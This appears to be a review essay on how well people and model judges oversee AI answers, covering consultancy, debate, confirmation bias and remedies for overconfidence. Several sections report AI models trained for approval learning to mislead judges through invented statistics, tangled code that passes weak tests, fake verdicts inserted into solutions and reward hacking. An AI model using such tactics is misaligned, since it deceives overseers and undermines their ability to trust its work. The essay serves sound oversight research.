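In consultancy, the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score 50%. Real systems mostly give their best answer, and always agreeing with an accurate one is hard to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore gave people questions that a model answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

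In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 about the question for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, less than they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments by an AI model, one for each answer, similar to the two-sided explanations in the study of entrance-exam problems. These participants moved less toward the model's answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong, which is when accuracy matters most to an overseer. The result for wrong answers comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned, so it needs repeating. Overall, these participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69%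 for the others, but they did not improve significantly more.

Oddly, the people who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 versus 0.329). Recchia and colleagues say this is because the others trusted the model more and the model was usually right. On the formula above, a judge who gives every answer from such a model a 75% chance scores about 0.19, while one who gives every answer 60% scores 0.21, though neither can tell which answers are wrong. A better calibration score may therefore reflect a good guess about the model's overall reliability rather than an ability to spot errors.

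Some participants spotted GPT-3.5's errors. The researchers read the 72 conversations after which a participant answered correctly even though the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. A more capable model might contradict itself less, and a deceptive one would try not to.

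The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

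After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. A person checking the bathtub explanation this way would confirm each true step without learning what the explanation had left out.

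Another possible explanation is that search results may have pointed toward the wrong answer on some of the harder questions, making people more confident in it without any help from GPT-4. To rule this out, the researchers would need a large group who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They had only ten such people, whose average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's.

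Those ten people's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. The 106 scored close to 75%, as would be expected if most of them had accepted the model's answers. Seeing the answer first may therefore raise weak researchers' scores and lower those of strong ones, though ten people are too few to establish this.

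Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the people alone and the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. This strategy requires people to recognize what they know but not to evaluate an argument, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can. In the published version of their paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues draw conclusions from their own disappointing results only about the simple protocols they tested.

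### Showing raters less of the AI's reasoning

Bridgers and colleagues studied the task of checking whether sentences written by an AI model are accurate, which companies already pay people to do. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average human rater. The researchers therefore wanted people's help mainly with the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure of. On these, it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 69% for unaided raters.

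Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth group saw none of it. Overall accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly, to 73.3%, only in the group that saw just the search results and quoted evidence. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this group was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the group did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% versus 61.5%).

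Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Raters had read several warnings that the material might mislead them. They relied too much on the verdict when it came with either the reasoning or a confidence score, but they were not significantly misled by the verdict alone or by versions that left it out.

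One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, in a single-turn debate where neither side could reply. Unlike one full output, this did not make raters worse when the fact-checker was wrong, but it also didn't help when the fact-checker was right. The raters may have ignored it. Parrish and colleagues had also found that very short debates didn't help, and a debater who can't respond to the other side has little chance to expose a gap in its argument.

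In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and evidence no longer helped them. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, and seeing the full output with the verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate overall. Most experiments on AI explanations test people once, so they may miss changes like this.

Bridgers and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the whole process, which few other studies do. In the earlier rounds, combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with a majority vote of unaided raters on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Giving those raters the evidence increased it to 91.3%. The gain was only two percentage points because people handled only about a seventh of the sentences, but it removed nearly a fifth of the remaining errors.

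### Whether the judges understood more

These experiments test the last two links in the chain, confidence in verdicts and the errors that an oversight process accepts. None of the four recent studies asked judges how well they felt they understood the subject and then tested whether they did. Judges rated their confidence in Rahman's and Carro's studies, and Rahman's judges also explained their verdicts in writing. Recchia's judges gave probabilities, and Bridgers and colleagues asked raters only for verdicts.

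The experiment that comes closest to testing understanding is by Carro and colleagues, who asked 89 judges a question that the debate had not covered. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% of the judges answered their first question correctly, and after it, 58.4% answered the new question correctly.

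When the second question was new, judges' accuracy was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Judges asked about the debated statement itself did no better, at 57.6%, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over. It might, but the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with nearly everything carrying over or with very little. Judges' confidence rose by only 4 points when the second question was new, compared with 10 when it was the same, so they don't seem to have felt that they had mastered the topic.

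Even a clear improvement would have shown only modest understanding. The debaters always argued in line with one of the two general beliefs, and anyone who became convinced that supersonic airliners had carried passengers could work out the answer about the accident without knowing how such aircraft fly or why governments objected to them. The question about the canoe and the rock is a stricter test of whether a reader understood the bathtub explanation.

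Carro and colleagues did not give the related question to judges who had talked to a consultant. Judges might apply a false argument to a related question just as readily as a true one, as the students who watched the wrong physics video did. Researchers could test this by asking judges, before they give a verdict, how well they could explain the issue to someone else, and then giving them a new problem to solve. If a misleading consultant raised judges' ratings of how well they could explain the issue but worsened their performance on the new problem, that would be direct evidence that the argument had created an illusion of understanding. Without these measures, the 16-point rise in confidence after consultancy may reflect trust in the AI as much as any sense of understanding.

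## Experiments with model judges and with training for approval

In the consultancy experiments, researchers told a model which answer to defend. Training a model for a judge's approval can teach it to persuade without that instruction, because the training rewards whatever the judge approves of. Several teams have tested whether models trained this way become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Recent tests mostly use another model as the judge, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give. So it also matters whether model judges respond to explanations as people do.

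### How training could favor clarity over correctness

If a share *a* of a model's answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F, then

approval = a × H + (1 − a) × F

Without explanations, the made-up judge from the first section accepted 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, this judge approves 50% of its answers. If the model were right 60% of the time, approval would rise by only 4 points. If it instead learned to write the explanations in that example, which raised the judge's acceptance of right answers (H) to 84% and of wrong ones (F) to 50%, approval would rise by 17 points. The model would have to be right 95% of the time to gain as much through accuracy alone.

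When clear writing is easier to learn than correct answers, training can therefore raise approval by making answers clearer rather than more accurate. This is likely on hard problems, because a model can write fluently about a problem it can't solve. Length, a confident tone or invented evidence could raise approval in the same way. But a clear layout could also help the judge see mistakes. F would then fall, and clarity would raise approval only when the answer is right.

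### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment with human evaluators. It used small models that are now far out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and an automatic scorer that imitated human judgments set its reward. The researchers tried two scorers, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. A second model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

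Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Before → after training | Answers, scorer based on verdicts | Answers, scorer based on preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' accuracy | 57% → 42% | 59% → 52% | 69% → 54% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |
| Change in overall approval | +6 points | +9 points | +14 points |

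The models' outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct after training. Evaluators in the first column did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on each answer both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

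Before training, the first model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence more convincingly. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. People in an earlier experiment had relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, and training seems to have removed that clue.

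The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. This shows that a model can win approval without anyone feeling that they understand its work. It is weak evidence on whether approval favors clear writing, because the reward for programs never depended on how readable they were. The question-answering model is a better test of that, and people seem to have responded more to consistency and apparent evidence in its answers than to plain wording.

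Evaluators were also completely certain of more wrong answers after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues advise caution about this result because the way they paid evaluators discouraged them from saying they were unsure. The study did not ask evaluators how well they felt they understood the answers.

Training can also make solutions easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with grade-school math problems. They first rewarded an OpenAI model only for getting the right answer. It began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers then tried a different method:

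1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are right.
2. A larger model practices two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

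Seventy-five people gave nearly 16,000 verdicts on solutions from the various models. They judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before any of this training, and many more of them were right. The model trained only for correctness still solved more problems, so making solutions easier to check meant giving up some accuracy.

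The sneaky solutions improved too. An early one was a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It set out every step clearly but divided wrong, getting 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four and so included the cost of one gallon too many. The clear layout did not in itself make the error easier or harder to catch, since a reader still had to redo the division.

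The model in the helpful role stayed honest because Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answers and used them in the reward. They also trained a model on the verifier's approval alone and found no significant change in how accurately people judged its solutions. That result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired, so it is weak evidence against the harm that Wen and colleagues found.

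### Training against a model judge

With model judges, researchers can follow the process through thousands of verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), they trained a model on school math problems, using a model judge's approval as the reward. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original, unchanged judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Using the same method to reward correct answers raised accuracy by three points and did not inflate the judge's approval.

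Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against various judges, in 12 combinations. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, but the judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations for which he recorded it. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to approve almost everything.

The wrong answers that fooled these judges looked ordinary. In one problem about three children drawing pictures, the model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which was nearly five times the size of the model, accepted the answer. The judge doesn't explain all of the failure to improve, because when Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of his two models gained about five points but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

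Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end of it (rank correlation −0.69). Even among judges of similar size from three model families, results varied widely. The share of wrong answers that a judge could initially reject but came to accept leveled off at between 37% and 85%.

It is less clear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. It could be the gap in ability between the judge and the model, or the judge's own ability. If the gap matters most, each new generation of models should fool the same human judges sooner. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the gap explanation. But 12 combinations are too few to settle the question, and nearly all of his judges were at least as capable as the models they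 judged, whereas human overseers may be less capable than theirs.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a judge that was weaker than the model being trained once training was under way. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a model's verdicts.) A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style math problems. In the baseline, a smaller Gemini model judged each solution alone. In the debate version, the judge also read a short objection from a critic, played by the same model that wrote the solution. If a share *r* of the judge's votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

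In the baseline, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result. Avoiding the decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

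The DeepMind researchers tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. In one, the model had to write its solutions in short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so the orderly format did not stop the model from exploiting the judge. In the other, the judge compared two solutions, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred some solutions for qualities other than correctness.

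The critic also learned bad habits, such as quibbling about wording and emphatically claiming fatal flaws, although it did point out some real gaps. Without a limit on the length of its objections, it won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It learned this only slowly, although it could learn to recognize correct solutions well, so persuading this judge was evidently a separate skill.

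According to the post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, users would see only the solver's first response, and the critic serves only to improve training. A user would therefore still read a one-sided explanation, though one that is more likely to be right. Nobody has tested whether people can spot the remaining errors in such solutions, or whether they overestimate how well they understand the solutions. The researchers expect people to design the rules and audit the results, not to judge each output.

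### Whether model judges can stand in for people

Kirchner and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that model judges can stand in for people. Solutions that a small model could check more easily were also easier for human evaluators to check, although the evaluators had no part in the training. This helps researchers looking for checkable explanations, at least in simple math.

Other exploits would probably not work on people. In the DeepMind baseline, nearly every solution eventually contained text presented as someone else's verdict, which most people would notice. The judge's evaluations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge never changed, but the solutions had led it to check less. A smooth explanation might also lead a person to check less, but the judge was responding partly to text that would have made a person suspicious.

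Carro and colleagues showed debates on the same scientific topics to both people and models, which allows a more direct comparison. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but most of the models did not benefit.

| Model judge | Accuracy before → after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% |
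| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than people who started at 41%. To reduce this advantage, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its answer may have been playing its assigned role, which differs from a person's reluctance to give up a conviction.

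How a judge uses criticism also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any training. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In the other two, judges often summarized the criticism instead of checking it. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly stated that the program had a special case for zero, and rejected the objection with high confidence. In a person, this would look like overconfidence in their understanding of the program.

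### What a model's stated confidence means

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, which described how much each fact had contributed to a forecast. The same two models served as the judges, standing in for non-expert readers. Across five experiments with 2,730 judgments, the explanations raised stated confidence without improving accuracy. No people took part, so these results could easily be mistaken for evidence about human readers.

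In one experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They saw either no explanation, the explanation for that week, or an explanation written for a different week.

| | No explanation | Right week | Wrong week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The evidence is weak for Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. Confidence rose by 0.14 and 0.09 of a point, and the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, adding an explanation to the same figures did not significantly change confidence. The text for the wrong week also had some relevant content, since it still described how the same forecasting system worked.

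Explanations had a clearer effect when the researchers gave the forecasting system implausible inputs, such as very low past consumption in winter, and asked the judges which forecasts were reliable. With explanations, the judges accepted 85% of the unreliable forecasts, up from 70%, and 98% of the reliable ones, up from 95%. By the earlier formulas, discrimination stayed at about 1.1 while acceptance bias went from −1.1 to −1.6, so the explanations made the judges more lenient but barely changed their ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. Although this was the largest effect on verdicts, the judges' stated confidence did not rise significantly, which would have suggested a feeling of understanding.

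Even a large rise in a model's stated confidence would not be evidence of such a feeling. Psychologists have some grounds for tracing part of a person's confidence rating to felt ease, because they can vary how hard the same words are to read. A language model that answers "4 out of 5" is producing text that fits the request. It learned from human writing, in which people who have been given reasons tend to sound surer, so it could reproduce that pattern without anything like ease of reading. The number also may not match the probabilities inside the model, which the default explanations in the trivia experiment conveyed poorly too.

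Lukassen and colleagues accept that their results are only "behavioural analogues" of what happens in people. They suspect the effect would be larger in human readers, whom they consider more susceptible to fluent text. It could just as well be smaller, since a person might notice that an explanation was about the wrong week. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with people to find out.

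## Tests of ways to correct judges' overconfidence

It is fairly easy to make people less sure of themselves. Researchers have done it by asking people to explain what they think they know, and AI developers try to do it with warnings. But doubt doesn't help judges find errors if they doubt correct answers as much as wrong ones. Tests of each remedy should therefore check whether judges feel they understand less, whether they get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and whether they only become more reluctant to accept any answer.

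If a remedy merely undid the effect of the explanations on the judge in the made-up table from the first section, it would stop 19 wrong answers in every hundred and lose 15 right ones, without improving the judge's discrimination between right and wrong answers. That could be worth having if mistakes do serious harm, but a general instruction to be stricter would have the same effect.

### Having judges explain

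Writing an explanation of something usually lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it. Judges can't write an explanation for every answer, though, so it matters whether the effect extends to things they haven't explained and whether it lasts.

Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested both. In the first experiment, 69 students rated how well they understood 12 household devices, explained six of them, and rated all 12 again. Average ratings started at about 4.1 out of 7 and fell by roughly half a point for the devices the students had explained and by roughly 0.9 for the others. Meyers and colleagues had also found that the drop spreads to things people haven't explained, but it is odd that the drop was larger for those devices. The order of the tasks may be responsible, because students re-rated each explained device right after explaining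 it but re-rated the others only after struggling through all six explanations.

Wilson also found that ratings for a device fell further when students thought their explanation of it was less complete, and when coders found fewer causal links in the explanation. Neither measure predicted how far ratings fell for the unexplained devices. This suggests that part of the drop comes from specific gaps people run into, and the rest from a more general loss of confidence. In a second experiment, the coders' count no longer predicted the drop in the best-fitting analysis, but the students' own sense of what they had left out still did. People seem to correct for the gaps they notice, which may differ from their actual gaps.

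In the second experiment, 133 students returned after about a week. Their ratings for the devices they had explained had partly recovered but were still well below where they started. They initially rated new devices at 2.9, about as low as those they had explained (3.1). Wilson takes this as a sign that the lesson carried over to new devices. It may have, but everyone rated the same six new devices, including an air conditioner and a humidifier, and nobody had rated them the week before, so these devices may just be harder to understand than a can opener.

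Wilson did not test what the students knew, so it is unclear whether the general part of the drop was justified. A judge who was too modest about their own understanding would set a higher threshold for accepting answers.

Feeling less knowledgeable also doesn't necessarily change what people do. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students how well they understood ChatGPT and how likely they were to hand in its text as their own schoolwork. Some then tried to explain how ChatGPT works, and the rest read a university's warning against using it in assignments. Explaining lowered students' ratings of their understanding, as it usually does. The warning raised them, even though it didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Neither explaining nor reading the warning changed how likely students said they were to hand in its text.

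Students' willingness to use ChatGPT had little room to fall, because most had said from the start that they were unlikely to hand in text it had written. Willingness to cheat on homework also depends on conscience as much as on trust. A decrease was still reasonable to expect after students' sense of understanding fell, because those who felt they understood ChatGPT better had also been more willing to use it (a correlation of 0.40). The result for the warning is more relevant to judges. The warning mentioned unreliable and invented sources, and students may have mistaken knowing about a weakness of the system for knowing how it works. About 36% of the students in the other group did something similar in their written explanations, describing what ChatGPT does for its users instead of how it works.

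Judges who have just discovered their own ignorance might also be easier to persuade, which would be dangerous if an AI did the persuading. In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, a master's thesis at MIT, Humiston (2023) found that people responded less to an argument about a policy if they had first tried to explain the policy, although Humiston had predicted that they would respond more. In the experiment on economists' opinions, however, feeling ignorant made people more receptive to experts, so the direction of the effect may depend on who is doing the persuading and how.

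If Humiston's result holds for judges, explaining first would protect them from a misleading adviser but also make them slower to accept a good one. It might also do harm in a debate, where judges have to give up a mistaken view once the opponent exposes it. Humiston adds that the finding that people's political attitudes become more moderate after they explain a policy has not replicated consistently. The drop in how well people feel they understand did replicate, in a much larger sample than before.

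### Explaining an AI's answer back to it

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people, mostly students, use one of four chatbots to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. They measured how well participants thought they understood the material and how well they did when tested on it. The first chatbot was an ordinary one that gave full answers. The second asked users to put each answer in their own words and then corrected them. The third offered counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints.

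Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3 on a written question. Those who explained the answers back rated themselves a little lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. Both changes are what one would want from a remedy, because they narrow the gap between confidence and understanding. However, each group had only about 21 people, and the difference in scores was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest gain was on the puzzle, among users of the chatbot that gave hints. The ordinary chatbot also wrote longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the others offered, so explaining may not have caused the difference.

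In oversight, this remedy would test whether a judge has followed the model's answer, but the judge needs to know whether the answer is right. The chatbot that marked the explanations was teaching correct material, so this weakness didn't show. If a judge explained the false bathtub answer back to the model that wrote it, the model could confirm that the judge had understood it perfectly. The judge would then understand a false explanation more accurately and have more reason to feel sure of it.

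### Thinking before accepting the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they can accept an answer automatically. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. As *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes this work, forcing designs withhold information or make people commit to a judgment before they see the recommendation, and they reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome.

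Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and the designs did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds generally, forcing designs work least well for the judges who most need them.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task, such as analyzing a set of product reviews, along with the draft it produced. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and possibly worse. In separate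 interviews, 12 people who tried both kinds of question found the what-if questions more helpful. A question about assumptions might have helped with the bathtub, since the explanation depended on ice keeping its volume as it melts.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gives enough detail to distinguish people getting better at telling right advice from wrong from people simply doubting all advice more. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the advice, and another quarter saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Of the two remaining groups, one saw words highlighted in red where the model had been less certain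 of its wording, and the other saw an argument for an answer that the advice did not name.

The figures below cover only logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns use the earlier formulas.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed (H) | Wrong advice followed (F) | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
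| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting mostly made people more wary of both right and wrong advice. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of well-placed to misplaced reliance (p = 0.04), but this result comes from two logic questions and did not recur in the bean task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears every time.

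In the bean task, leaving the answer implicit meant that people had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves to find out what the model recommended. This made them less likely to follow advice of either kind, but hardly changed how well they told helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The share who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Sensitivity (d') stayed at about 0.3, while the criterion (c) rose from −1.2 to −0.3. Relative to the time they took over their first answer, participants also spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on the plain version.

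None of this corrected their confidence. Across all the groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. With the disclaimer, however, confidence rose less among people who had wrongly followed the advice than among those who had rightly followed it.

Everyone in this experiment, including the comparison group, answered before seeing the advice, so the results don't show the effect of committing to an answer first. Doing so may have made all the groups more careful. It can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the recommendations, although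 they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Holding on to a first answer helps people whose confidence is justified. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves relied on AI more sensibly.

### Harder-to-read text

If easy reading makes people overconfident, making text harder to read might get them to think more carefully. In a well-known experiment with 40 people, those who saw math problems like the soup-and-crackers one in a hard-to-read font were more likely to solve them. The idea appealed to teachers because changing a font costs nothing.

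The finding that a hard-to-read font helps people solve problems didn't hold up. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on the share of problems people solved. This larger investigation included over 7,000 people, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, on paper or on screens, or in different settings. The hard font only made people slightly slower. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, likewise found that Sans Forgetica, a font designed to improve memory by being hard to read, did not improve it.

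These experiments concern fonts, and awkward wording could still have an effect, though probably not a useful one. In the climate study by Scharrer and colleagues, difficult texts lowered students' agreement even with true claims. If an overseer asked a model to write less clearly, the judge might accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and real errors would be harder to find.

### Showing how sure the AI is

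A confidence label gives the judge new information, so unlike a hard-to-read font, it could help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the trivia experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence had this effect. Such labels are risky when the model's confidence is wrong.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for ten puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label was apt for eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading for seven, with the reverse pairing, and medium for the other five. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was apt and by 2 when it was misleading.

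With misleading labels, people were more inclined both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. On the researchers' odds-based measures, the tendency to accept wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and the tendency to reject right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A low label on a right answer therefore seems to have misled people even more than a high label on a wrong one.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the labels were off, because they then rated the advice as slightly less useful. A simpler reading is that people followed the labels. Each participant saw both kinds of label mixed together, so a high or low label was right for only eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. People who had noticed this would have ignored the labels. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference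 between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves.

The apt labels were also perfectly accurate, which no real system's labels would be. People could use them to decide which answers to reject, so the gain in accuracy does not mean that anyone got better at evaluating arguments. This may not matter to an overseer who wants correct verdicts and has a model with reliable confidence, but it matters a great deal if the judge is supposed to catch a model that is confidently wrong, because the label then makes the judge more likely to accept the wrong answer. Training could make this worse, since rewarding a model for approval would encourage it to display high confidence regardless of how likely it is to be right.

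### Changing how the AI argues

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested whether the style of advice can make people reflect. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true. One claim was that Martin Van Buren was the tenth president of the United States. Participants could ask for advice, and did so about three quarters of the time. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight styles, all based on the same kind of evidence from Wikipedia. One style stated the key fact, another built up to it step by step, a third left it out, and a fourth surrounded it with absurdities, for example by calling noble gases generous and high-class. The other four styles were a distraction, a rival interpretation, a probing question and an attempt to mislead.

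Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards. The step-by-step style raised it most, by 22 points, and the absurd style raised it by 18. Probing questions did not help at all and took people 18 seconds longer than the plain fact. Most importantly for overconfidence, people became more confident under all eight styles, including the three that did not significantly improve accuracy and those meant to make people doubt or reflect.

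The comparison between styles is less reliable, because each style came with its own five claims, and some claims may have been easier to correct than others. The absurd advice also contained the correct facts, so people could have ignored the rest and used those. Participants also learned the right answer after every claim, so they could work out which styles to trust.

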